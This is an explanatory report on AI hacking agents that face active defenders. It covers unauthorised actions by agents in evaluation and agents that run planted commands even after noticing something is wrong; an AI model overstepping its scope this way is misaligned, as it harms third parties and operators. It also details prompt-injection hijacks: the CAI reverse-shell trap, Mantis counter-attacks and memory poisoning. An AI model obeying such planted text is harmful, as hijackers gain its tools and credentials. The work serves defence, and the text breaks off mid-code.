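# AI hacking agents facing active adversaries: how they fail, what their errors cost, and how to bound them

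## What an AI hacking agent is, and what changes when the target responds

An AI hacking agent, or offensive agent, is a language model that uses tools to plan and carry out a computer intrusion itself. It scans a network, tries to exploit a weakness, reads the result and picks the next step. Security firms use such agents for penetration testing, in which the owner of a system pays someone to break into it and report how. Criminal groups and state hacking units use them too, sometimes with the same software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls these packages "agentic offensive frameworks". CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency had responded to numerous incidents involving them in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. In CISA's view, the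 frameworks make attacks faster and larger in scale without changing the attackers' techniques.

The field is young. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong et al., 2026) covers 81 papers, two from 2023 and 37 from 2025. Early systems only suggested what to do. PentestGPT, the best known, kept track of a test and proposed commands, but a person had to run them and relay the results. That person slowed the work but also filtered what reached the model, since they would notice anything odd in a server's reply. Developers removed this filter when they gave the model its own command line.

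### The loop and its parts

*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) describes the agent's work as an observe–plan–act cycle. The software around the model (the harness) assembles a block of text containing standing instructions, the task, a record of what has happened so far and the latest output from the target. The model replies with text that includes a command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the block and calls the model again. A long intrusion repeats this cycle many times. The model does not connect to the network directly, so everything it learns about the target during the run comes from data that other machines return.

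Harnesses differ in what they add to this core. HackingBuddyGPT is close to the minimum, with a model, a remote shell (a command line on another machine) and no lasting memory. A planner tracks the overall goal and breaks it into tasks. Memory preserves findings once the record grows too long for the model to read whole; HackSynth, for instance, has a second component that keeps summarising the history. Retrieval fetches documents from outside the conversation, such as descriptions of known vulnerabilities or notes on earlier attacks. Some harnesses add a reflection step, in which the model reviews its own past actions. The larger ones split the work among sub-agents. In AutoPentester, a supervisor assigns subtasks to specialised workers, which return their output as text.

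Each part makes the agent more capable but also gives outside text another place to enter or stay. In T Y and Nath's account, the context boundary separates the operator's trusted instructions from everything supplied at run time, and the execution boundary separates the text a model writes from the commands a machine carries out. A hostile sentence matters when it crosses both. Human review could stop it at the execution boundary, but several frameworks in their comparison, including HackSynth and HackingBuddyGPT, have no human oversight.

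### One authorised test, from contract to report

In an invented but ordinary case, a hospital group hires a testing firm, and the two sign rules of engagement, the written terms of the test. These set the scope, which is the systems the agent may touch and the actions it may take. Here the systems are a range of internal addresses and a patient-booking site. The rules forbid certain actions, such as overloading a server or altering records. They also fix the hours, name a contact on each side and list the conditions for stopping. The firm puts these terms into the agent's instructions. A careful firm also builds some of them into the harness, so that the shell cannot reach an address outside the range, whatever the model writes.

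He et al. list the usual phases of a test as reconnaissance, scanning, exploitation, privilege escalation, lateral movement and reporting. In reconnaissance, the agent reads the hospital's website, its domain records and any code its staff have published. Text that the target controls first reaches the agent in this phase, before the agent has attacked anything.

During scanning, each network service returns a banner, a line that states its software and version. Administrators can set many banners to any text they like. The agent treats the version number as fact and searches for known flaws in that version, so a false banner also changes what it retrieves. The retrieved text may come from a public write-up by someone who is not a party to the contract.

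To exploit a target, the agent sends a crafted request and reads the reply, which might be an error page or a login prompt. The agent has to infer from that reply whether the attack worked, so its evidence comes from the target itself.

Suppose the agent now has an ordinary user's access to one server. To gain administrator rights (privilege escalation), it reads configuration files, scripts and command histories, looking for passwords. It reads more of the target's text in this phase than in any other. The defender could have planted text for the agent in any of those files, and any password it finds could be a canary, a decoy credential or file that raises an alert when someone uses or reads it.

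With a working password, the agent moves to other machines, a step called lateral movement. Memory begins to matter at this stage, because a note made on the first server shapes decisions on the fifth, long after the agent can no longer see the page the note came from. Scope also gets harder to judge. A script may mention a backup server at an unfamiliar address, and that server may belong to the hospital or to a supplier that never authorised the test. T Y and Nath use the term "policy proximity" to describe how authorised and unauthorised commands can be nearly identical. For example, a scan of the wrong company may differ from a scan of the right one by a single digit in the address.

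At the end, the agent writes its report from the record of the engagement, so anything the target planted in that record can end up in the report and reach its readers. Only the firm's instructions come from a party the agent should obey, but they are in the same block of text as the banners, error pages and scripts.

### Who runs these agents

The hospital authorises its testing firm to work within a set scope. If the firm's agent goes outside that scope, the firm breaches its contract and may also break the law.

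Model developers and government institutes test offensive agents, usually in a cyber range (a simulated network built for practising or measuring attacks) and often with the model's safety refusals switched off. Nobody outside the test should be at risk, but according to the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, four developers disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation between July and October 2026.

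Criminals have no scope to keep to. Much of the evidence about them concerns ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing framework that connects to outside models. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that police in South Korea arrested seven suspects accused of attacking more than 90 organisations and stealing about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. The FBI's alert of November 2026, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, describes intrusions that went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI also found that attackers favour the DeepSeek Flash models, which are cheap and show no observable guardrails when the user frames the work as penetration testing.

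States also use ARTEX. The security company CrowdStrike attributes one ARTEX campaign to a Chinese espionage group it calls Vapor Panda. Reports differ on how many organisations the campaign breached. iAfrica reports more than 200 targeted and at least nine compromised, while The Vanguard USA cites CrowdStrike for about 140 breached in 11 days. The figure of 140 may count attempts rather than breaches. A defender who catches an ARTEX agent cannot tell from the software alone whether a contractor, a thief or a foreign service sent it.

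### What they can do when nobody responds

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a test range called Zero Energy. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with three separate Windows domain structures, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on the machines. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the designers planted no route in. The agent's goal was to obtain a stored form of the research domain's administrator password. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

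GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The low price is one reason such agents' failures matter. At $168 a run, $100,000 buys nearly 600 runs, so a mistake that occurs once in a hundred runs would occur about six times.

The result has limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. It had meant to test whether the agents could break in from outside, but a misconfigured router let them reach internal services from the start. One of Windows' built-in protections for stored credentials was off. Most important for this report, the range had no security team and no incident response, human or automated.

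Weaker models do worse, even in easier tests. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) describes an academic evaluation of 19 models on 300 servers, each running a vulnerable service alongside one or three secure ones. Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%. These servers also had no defenders responding to the attack.

Irregular, a company that evaluates models for their developers, tested evasion, which is closer to facing an opponent. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averages 100% on short network-attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. On evasion it scores 52%, against 51% for Sol. The comparison covers only two models and one company's tasks, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it suggests that skill at breaking in can improve while skill at staying hidden barely changes.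 Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre making a similar point about Zero Energy, that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade "a capable security operations team".

### Who answers them

An active adversary responds to the agent or prepares the environment against it. A target that does neither is passive, even if its owner has secured it well.

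The most familiar opponent is the defender who blocks the agent by disconnecting a machine, cancelling a password or filtering requests. Even automatic filters used to be enough. In PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark, every agent scored zero on the tasks protected by a web application firewall, according to He and colleagues, though newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Human defenders can be slow to block an agent. Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems points out in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour.

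Other defenders use deception. Their standard tool is the honeypot, a decoy system with no real use, so any contact with it is suspect. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects today's agents to run into honeypots because the agents favour speed over stealth. The Vanguard USA reports one example, in which Amazon's decoy sensors captured records from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026.

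A defender may also strike back by intruding into the attacker's systems or damaging them, which is usually called hack-back. Those systems are sometimes easy to find. By early November 2026, researchers had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles open to the public internet.

The last kind of opponent is a third party that wants the agent rather than the target. It may want the access the agent has gained, the passwords it has collected or the account that pays for its model. Such accounts are valuable to attackers, and in one operation Amazon described, stolen AI keys paid for the model used to search for more keys. A third party does not need to own anything the agent attacks, because it can plant text in a public document or offer a corrupted tool. In the hospital's case, it could be an intruder who was already in the network when the authorised tester's agent arrived.

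These opponents differ from a passive target first in that they choose what the agent sees. A neglected server may display a misleading version number by accident, and a success rate over 300 servers averages over such accidents. An adversary can choose whatever display hurts the agent most, so the average is a poor predictor of the outcome. Running the agent against more passive servers won't show how it performs against the opponent's best choice, which is what an operator needs to know.

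If an opponent controls the machine, an agent that doubts a reading gains little by repeating the scan or opening a second file, because the opponent can fake both results. On a passive machine, the same check is often sound.

The adversary can also adapt. On Zero Energy the agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments and rebuilt their tools when something failed, and a failed experiment lost them only time and computing. Against a security team, the same experiment may reveal the agent. If a password that worked an hour ago stops working, the agent has to guess whether it made an error or someone has noticed it. Defenders with access to the same model can also prepare before an attack by testing traps on it in private for as long as they like. Because one family of models dominates attackers' use of ARTEX, a trap that works on that family might catch many unrelated operators.

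Human hackers have dealt with decoys and alert defenders for decades, but an AI agent's opponent can also give it instructions that it may follow. A human tester who found an order in a server's banner would ignore it. A language model receives both the banner and its operator's orders as text through the same channel, and has to tell them apart by their content and by any labels the harness attaches. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. If the agent then acts for that person instead of its operator, it has been hijacked, and the hijacker can use every tool and password it holds.

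## How hostile text takes over an attacking agent

At nearly every step, an offensive agent requests text from its opponent's systems, so it has many more chances than an email assistant to read a planted instruction. An operator could protect an email assistant by having it ignore mail from strangers, but a penetration testing agent has to read responses from untrusted systems to test them.

The agent's job also makes planted commands look normal. A shell command in the middle of a restaurant review is out of place, which is a clue that it may be planted. In a security test, the agent looks for stray commands and encoded strings because they may point to a flaw or an earlier break-in. The harness may also prompt the model to exploit any weakness it finds.

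An attacking agent that acts on planted text can do more damage than a chatbot with no tools, which can only produce a bad answer. The agent can run shell commands, often on a machine that also stores the operator's passwords and keys.

### The attack on CAI

CAI (Cybersecurity AI) is a security-testing framework from Alias Robotics. Oracle's Per Mannermaa Rynning discovered that a web server could take over CAI's agents and reported the flaw to the company. The paper *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025) describes the attack in four stages.

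The agent starts with a routine request for the server's headers, the technical information that precedes a web page. The headers look ordinary, so the agent concludes that it has found a legitimate service worth investigating and requests the whole page. This second reply contains the planted text, which is disguised as a notice to the system and includes a statement that there is a vulnerability and an encoded command.

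At this point the agent mistakes the trap for a vulnerability in the target, reports it, and decodes the string. The string is a reverse shell, a command that makes the machine running it connect to a waiting server and give that server control of its command line. An experienced tester would probably notice that running the command would give the server access to the tester's own machine and do nothing to the target. But the agent treats it as the exploit its task calls for and prepares to run it. The researchers intercepted the command at that point, less than 20 seconds after first contact.

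CAI already had a safeguard against this. It wrapped tool output in markers with an instruction to treat the contents as data, but the agent followed the planted text anyway. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning argue that the model took the markers as a sign that the text was trustworthy, but they report no comparison of runs with and without markers, so this is a guess. A simpler explanation is that the markers are just more text, which a model follows only as far as it has been trained to, and which a hostile server can imitate, as some versions of the attack did.

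The paper claims 100% success across 14 variants, meaning that each variant worked at least once. The variants differ mainly in how they disguise the command. The attack succeeded in 128 of 140 attempts, or 91.4%. The plainest variants worked in all 20 attempts, while instructions inside code comments worked in 7 of 10. The average time was 20.1 seconds. After the makers added a four-layer defence, none of the same attacks succeeded.

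CAI's makers have little reason to invent a flaw in their own product, though they do have a reason to advertise one they have just repaired. Their test is good evidence that a server could hijack this agent. It is much weaker evidence about other agents, because the paper does not name the model CAI was running and the researchers wrote their variants while working with this one harness. The 91% is best read as the success rate of an attacker who has studied the tool in advance. That is a realistic case, since attackers can download CAI and practise on it.

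Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning trace the weakness to the way language models work. A model breaks its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and processes them with an operation called attention, which sets how much each token draws on the others:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $q_i$ encodes what information is relevant to token $i$, the key $k_j$ encodes the features of token $j$ used for matching, and $v_j$ encodes the information token $j$ contributes to the output. The product of $q_i$ and $k_j$ is the pair's score. Dividing by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the fraction turns them into weights $w_{ij}$ that add up to one. The output $o_i$ is the sum of all the $v_j$, weighted by $w_{ij}$. The formula has no term for where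 a token came from, so it processes a server's banner and an operator's order with the same arithmetic. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger making a similar point, that any untrusted data a system puts into a model's query influences the output.

This argument shows that the architecture does not guarantee a separation between orders and data. A model may still disregard planted orders, because $q$, $k$ and $v$ all depend on training, and training can teach it to give such orders very little weight. Experiments are needed to measure how well training has done this.

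### Mantis, a defence that hijacks the attacker

Defenders can exploit the same weakness. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, a program that a defender can install on a machine without knowing its real flaws. Alongside the machine's real services, Mantis runs a decoy, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins or a login page with a well-known type of database flaw. Agents tend to try these weaknesses early because they are common in public hacking exercises, which models have read about in training. Mantis can also hide a hint in the decoy's banner that the service is vulnerable.

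Mantis waits for the agent to break into the decoy and treats the break-in as a sign of an attack, since a visitor who exploits a flaw is probably hostile. It then adds a message to the decoy's next reply. A person looking at the screen would not see the message, but the model reads the raw text, which includes it.

The message tells the agent that it has almost succeeded and gives it one last step. Pasquini and colleagues found that this worked better than older injections, which tell a model to ignore its instructions. Their explanation is that an agent that has just broken into something is already committed to finishing the job. The CAI attack works in much the same way. In both cases, the planted text fits the agent's goal and changes only the means, so a model checking for orders that contradict its task may miss it.

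In the passive mode, called a tarpit, the message leads the agent into a fake file store whose folders endlessly produce new subfolders. None of the agents turned back once inside. Each listing can contain thousands of names, and the operator pays for the model to read them all. The cost depended on the harness. The version of PentestGPT in the test put recent results back into each new prompt, which made it expensive, while HackingBuddyGPT cut off long inputs and stayed cheap.

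Mantis's active mode leads the agent to run a program that gives the defender a shell on the attacker's machine. Models often refused when the message openly asked for a reverse shell, because they recognised the command as malicious. Mantis therefore had the agent download a program and run it without reading it. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that such a counterattack raises legal and ethical problems and gains little against an attacker who keeps the agent on an isolated machine.

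The Mantis experiments tested both modes on three agents, PentestGPT (modified to run without a person), AutoPenAgent and HackingBuddyGPT, using mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the models. The targets were three practice machines that the training platform HackTheBox rates "very easy", with ten runs for each combination of agent, model, machine and defence. Without Mantis, the agents broke in and retrieved a secret file in at least six runs out of ten, and usually in nine or ten. With Mantis, fewer than 3% of attacks succeeded, and Mantis achieved its aim in about 95.4% of runs. In the active mode, that aim was to get a working shell on the attacker's machine, which went further than the CAI demonstration.

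Easy targets made the test harder for Mantis, because an agent could find the real flaw before it reached the decoy. Most of Mantis's failures happened when an agent made mistakes in attacking the decoy and moved on to a real service. Those agents never received the planted message, so their escapes are not evidence that they could resist it. A more skilled agent would have reached the message more often.

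### How far newer models resist

The Mantis figures come from 2024 models. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of how to identify the models behind attacks, notes that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist injection. Some defenders have stopped relying on injection. For example, the decoys in *Optional Traps* (2026) contain no hidden instructions, so they work the same way regardless of how a model handles prompts.

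*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) compared how often planted text hijacks eight different models. Shah tested them in April 2026 as assistants that read cloud service logs and repair faults. Like hacking agents, these assistants have a shell and read text that outsiders can influence. Shah ran each of 32 planted messages five times per model and counted a hijack when the first dangerous command the model issued exactly matched the planted one.

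| Model | Hijacked | Flagged the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 0 of 160 trials |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 10 of 160 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 15 of 160 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 14 of 160 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 16 of 160 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 34 of 160 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 128 of 160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 115 of 160 |

Sonnet never ran the planted command, but in 31 of its 160 trials it ran a different dangerous command that it came up with itself. It ran no dangerous commands on harmless logs, so the planted text was still affecting what it did. Disguising the text also made a large difference. GPT-4o refused a crude message in all five trials but obeyed one that posed as a standard repair procedure in all five.

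When Shah told the models to report their findings and carry out no repairs, every model except Llama fell below 2%. An offensive agent can't use this remedy, because its job is to run commands.

His messages were also fixed in advance, whereas a determined opponent would keep revising them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used a group of AI agents that shared notes as they searched for messages that worked. Even the most robust models remained vulnerable to the strongest versions of this attacker. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, which anyone can download and run, resisted very poorly despite high scores on standard tests of ability.

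The FBI found that attackers who use ARTEX favour the DeepSeek Flash models, so the DeepSeek result is relevant to criminal use. A criminal's agent may well be easier to hijack than one run by an authorised tester who pays for a leading commercial model. This is an inference from general tests, not from tests of ARTEX.

Leading commercial models can also fail, particularly when the planted text doesn't look like an order. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of rapid AI deployment, showed this in 2026 with a test called Friendly Fire. The institute tested two coding agents that companies also use to look for vulnerabilities: Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Both ran in a mode that skips user approval for commands an automatic classifier considers safe.

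The researchers copied geopy, an open-source library for looking up geographic locations, and added a few files. The documentation now recommended a script for security checks. The script appeared to use standard tools, but it also launched a planted program, and a decoy source file made that program look harmless. The user asked only for a security test of the library. The agent found the recommendation, inspected the script, judged it safe and ran it without asking, which let the researchers run code of their choice on the machine.

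The files were designed for Sonnet 4.6, but they also worked on the other three models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 detected that the added files were not part of the original library, and Opus 4.8 detected that the program didn't match its supposed source, but both ran the program anyway. In an earlier, blunter attempt, the maintainer of another project planted an instruction to delete tests and code. Claude Code detected it and stopped.

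The AI Now Institute gives no success rate, saying only that the researchers repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", so the test can't be used to rank the models or estimate how often the attack would succeed against users. The attack ended once the planted program ran, and the researchers did not try to break out of an isolated environment. The institute concludes that no change to the models can fix the flaw, but a single demonstration can't establish that. The test does show that a model can examine planted code, notice something wrong with it and still run it. Offensive agents could be attacked the same way, because they read a target's published code during reconnaissance.

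### Flaws from the model and flaws from the harness

All these attacks reach the agent as text during a run. T Y and Nath include them in a broader classification of six kinds of attack on penetration-testing agents. Three exploit weaknesses that any agent inherits from its underlying model. The other three become possible only when the harness adds memory, other agents or tools.

| Source of the flaw | Point of attack | Example | What the opponent needs |
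|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Initial training | Poisoned data plants a hidden behaviour that survives later safety training | Access to the training data |
| Model | Later training | A malicious add-on weakens the model's safeguards | Access to the tuning data or add-ons |
| Model | Use | A server's reply contains a planted instruction | Influence over what the agent reads |
| Harness | Memory and retrieved documents | A false document misleads the agent whenever it looks something up | Influence over what the agent reads or stores |
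| Harness | Other agents | One hijacked agent passes hostile instructions to its partners | Access to messages between agents |
| Harness | Tools | A false description leads the agent to misuse a tool | Control of a tool, plug-in or its output |

T Y and Nath consider the most realistic opponent to be one who influences what the agent reads, since the target is an untrusted source. Such an opponent can plant replies and, if the harness has a memory, make their effect last.

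*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) measured that lasting effect on an assistant with no hacking role. The researchers put a malicious document among those the assistant could search, and the assistant saved the document's rule to its memory. When it later recalled the rule, GPT-5.1 sent data to the attacker's address in 10 of 10 runs. In an earlier version of the experiment, a software error had stored only a label in place of the rule. When the researchers reintroduced that error, the attack failed in all 10 runs, which is good evidence that it depended on the stored text. A planted note could steer the hospital's tester from one server to the next in the same way.

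When several agents work together, hostile text can also reach an agent without any sign of where it came from. If a worker agent reads a planted page and repeats its instruction in a report, the supervisor agent receives that instruction from a member of its own system. T Y and Nath cite Agent Smith, an attack in which one infected agent passes hostile content to others and the infection spreads like a computer worm. Tools give attackers another way in. An agent reads a tool's description before deciding how to use it, so whoever writes the description can influence the agent before it contacts any target.

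T Y and Nath rate CAI as highly exposed to all six kinds of attack because it supports many models, agents and outside tools. They rate HackingBuddyGPT, which has a bare shell and no lasting memory, as having low exposure to attacks on memory and high exposure to planted text and tool abuse. They based these ratings on published designs and did not attack the frameworks, so a high rating means that an opening exists but does not measure how often an attack through it would work.

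### What a captor gains

Whoever takes over an agent may be the defender it was attacking or a third party with no interest in either side. Credentials are the quickest thing to steal. In one of the CAI variants, the agent sent the hostile server its environment variables (settings that programs on a machine can read), including the key to a paid AI service. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning warn that one hostile server could collect such keys from many testers who scan it. During a test, an agent may also hold the client's passwords.

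The record of the test can be more useful to a thief than the keys. In the hospital's case, it would list the machines with known flaws, the passwords that worked and the routes from one system to the next. A thief who copied it halfway through the test would know how to break in before the hospital had received the findings.

A shell on the operator's machine also gives an intruder a foothold in the machine's network, where a testing firm may keep reports on dozens of clients. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that when the agent belongs to a criminal, a defender could use this foothold to identify the attacker, seize the machine or enter the attacker's network.

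The captor can also leave the agent running and give it new work. During an authorised test, the hospital's staff expect scans and failed logins from the testing firm's addresses, so they may ignore an intrusion from those addresses. If the captor uses the agent to attack a different company, that company's logs will show the testing firm as the source.

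## Keeping hostile text from steering the agent

An operator can try to stop planted instructions by training the model to resist them, by filtering the text and commands that pass through the harness, or by using a separated design, in which text from the target can't determine the agent's actions. Training relies on the model recognising attacks it has never seen. Filtering relies on hostile text, or the command it leads to, looking different from ordinary work. A separated design depends less on the model resisting attacks, but it requires that someone can plan the work before the agent reads anything from the target.

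### How well trained models resist

Developers train models on examples of planted instructions so that the models give text from tools less authority than the operator's orders. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition that tested how well models resist such instructions. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

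Even 0.5% is a lot against a persistent opponent. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be

$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 0.63$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better than this. Participants also found attack strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 behaviours tested and several model families.

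Results differ on benchmarks with fixed attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) ran 949 test cases with planted instructions on each of five models, in simulated office, banking and travel tasks. No attack hijacked GPT-5.5, and 1.5% hijacked Claude Fable 5, compared with 24.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36.1% for GPT-4.1. The rate for the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was only 2.1%, but it completed just 27.8% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacker's. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 8.5% in the competition, 24.6% in this benchmark and 53.8% in Shah's log-reading test, so a hijack rate is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

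The competition's organisers share successful attacks with the developers, who can then train against them, so the results become outdated. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs a recurring contest with several developers, AISI and AISI's US counterpart. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. These contests cover coding, computer use and other tool use. They don't cover penetration testing, where planted commands look less out of place than in those tasks.

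### CAI's four layers

After their agent was hijacked, CAI's makers added a container and three sets of filters. The container is a disposable environment where the agent runs its commands. It limits what a hijacker can reach, as long as the container software has no flaw that lets the hijacker out, but it doesn't prevent the hijacking itself.

Another layer inspects the replies to the agent's download commands. If a reply matches a pattern from the attacks, the model gets an error message instead. Other replies reach the model labeled as outside data, though this kind of label had failed to stop the original attack. A file filter stops the agent from saving scripts that decode a hidden string and run it, because some hijacked agents had used such scripts to get around a block on direct commands. The last layer checks input with more patterns and a second AI model, and blocks outgoing requests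 that would send the machine's settings to a server.

With all these layers in place, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning report that none of their 140 attempts succeeded. They give only the combined result, so readers can't tell which layer stopped which attack. They report a delay of under 12 milliseconds in their summary but a mean of 12.3 in their results. Either delay is trivial, but a model normally takes much longer than that to answer, so the AI check probably ran rarely or wasn't part of the measurement.

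The paper also claims a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but it reports tests only on attacks and gives no data to support that figure. To support it with 95% confidence, the researchers would have needed to test about 3,000 harmless replies and get no false positives. False positives matter in this job because an agent that can't read encoded strings and odd shell code will miss real flaws.

### Why known attacks are a weak test

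The researchers tried 14 attack texts ten times each against CAI, and none of the 140 attempts succeeded. If those attempts were independent samples of the attacks CAI will face, the true success rate would be below about 2%, with 95% confidence. If repeats of one text tell us little, the sample is closer to 14, and the bound rises to about 19%. Even that bound is too low, because the filters look for features of those same texts.

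An opponent who adapts makes the problem worse. Let $p(a)$ be the chance that attack $a$ gets past a defence. A test on $n$ known attacks estimates their average, while an opponent with enough time looks for the maximum over the set $A$ of all the texts it could write:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(a_i), \qquad p_{\text{worst}} = \max_{a \in A} p(a)$$

An agent that resists all 14 hostile texts in a test may still be steered every time by a different text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports adaptive attacks that bypassed 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

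The gap also appears when researchers hold the model and the tasks constant. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest fixed attack on each of several defences with the strongest attack that adapts after failures. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the adaptive ones 41.8%. Adaptive attacks succeeded as much as 50% of the time against some defences that had stopped nearly all the fixed ones, so a buyer who ranked products by the fixed test could have picked one of the worst.

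A filter written in ordinary program code has held up against an adaptive attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an AI attacker that tried to extract secrets and refined its messages over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The code filter, which checked each response before releasing it, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. This works because the secrets are known in advance, so the code can search for them, and no message can make it skip the search. A testing firm could protect its own keys in the same way. Harmful commands are harder to catch because they have no fixed form to search for.

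### Guardrails made for conversation

CAI's makers at least wrote their filters for a hacking agent. Most guardrails come from chat products, and T Y and Nath argue that chat designers could rely on conditions that a penetration test doesn't meet: a person supervises, the exchange lasts one turn, the input comes from a trusted source, and the output is only text. In the hospital's test, nobody reads most of the agent's steps, the run lasts for hours, the target supplies much of the input, and the output includes commands that a machine will run.

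A filter that judges one step at a time has trouble with long runs. T Y and Nath cite STAC, an attack that chains tool calls that look harmless individually. A filter that checks only the text of a scan command also can't determine whether the contract allows scanning that address. The operator can't just make the filter stricter about attack commands, because the agent needs them to do its job.

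T Y and Nath assessed 20 frameworks from their published designs. In all 20, they found this conflict between safety filters and offensive work, as well as commands whose effects are unclear before they run.

Filtering is even harder when an agent keeps memory between sessions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a document that corrupts an agent's memory in one session and changes its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later, with nothing unusual to detect at either point. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions.

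### Designs that separate control from data

Operating systems have long faced a similar problem. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) traces the solution to programs split into a privileged part that can do sensitive things and an unprivileged part that handles hostile users and can ask for help only through a narrow interface. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. It describes six ways to build agents, all designed so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action.

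| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Change what goes into those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document separately and returns a restricted answer | Make the answer about its own document wrong |
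| Dual model | A planner with tools handles a reader's results as named variables and never sees their contents | Corrupt the contents |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a whole program that calls tools and readers | Corrupt the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's request once the model has acted on it | Influence the step before the removal |

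The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. Its planner receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the tools' output, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. To extract information from an untrusted page, the program calls a second, quarantined model that can read the page but has no tools. That model returns a value in a format the program has specified, such as a number or a date.

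An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that inspects the tags and allows or blocks the call. A policy might forbid sending private data to an address that came from an untrusted email. As a result, only trusted information can determine which tool calls are possible and in what order, a guarantee that Peters-Gill and colleagues call "control-flow integrity".

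The planner in CaMeL still reads tool descriptions, which a malicious supplier could poison. According to *SPA* (2026), a later system named ACE closes that route by hiding the names and descriptions of installed tools from the planner, which instead uses abstract descriptions of the abilities a task needs.

### One planted command in two designs

Suppose the hospital's booking page contains hidden text with instructions for security tools to confirm a flaw by running a certain command. In an ordinary loop, the harness downloads the page and adds it to the block that holds the firm's instructions. The model, whose task is to find flaws, reads the claim about one and writes the command, which the harness then runs on the firm's machine.

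In a separated design, the planner would write a program like this before any contact with the page:

```
page    = download(booking_site)
product = reader(page, "Which web server is this?", one_of=KNOWN_SERVERS)
version = reader(page, "Which version?", format="number.number")
for check in firm_library(product, version):
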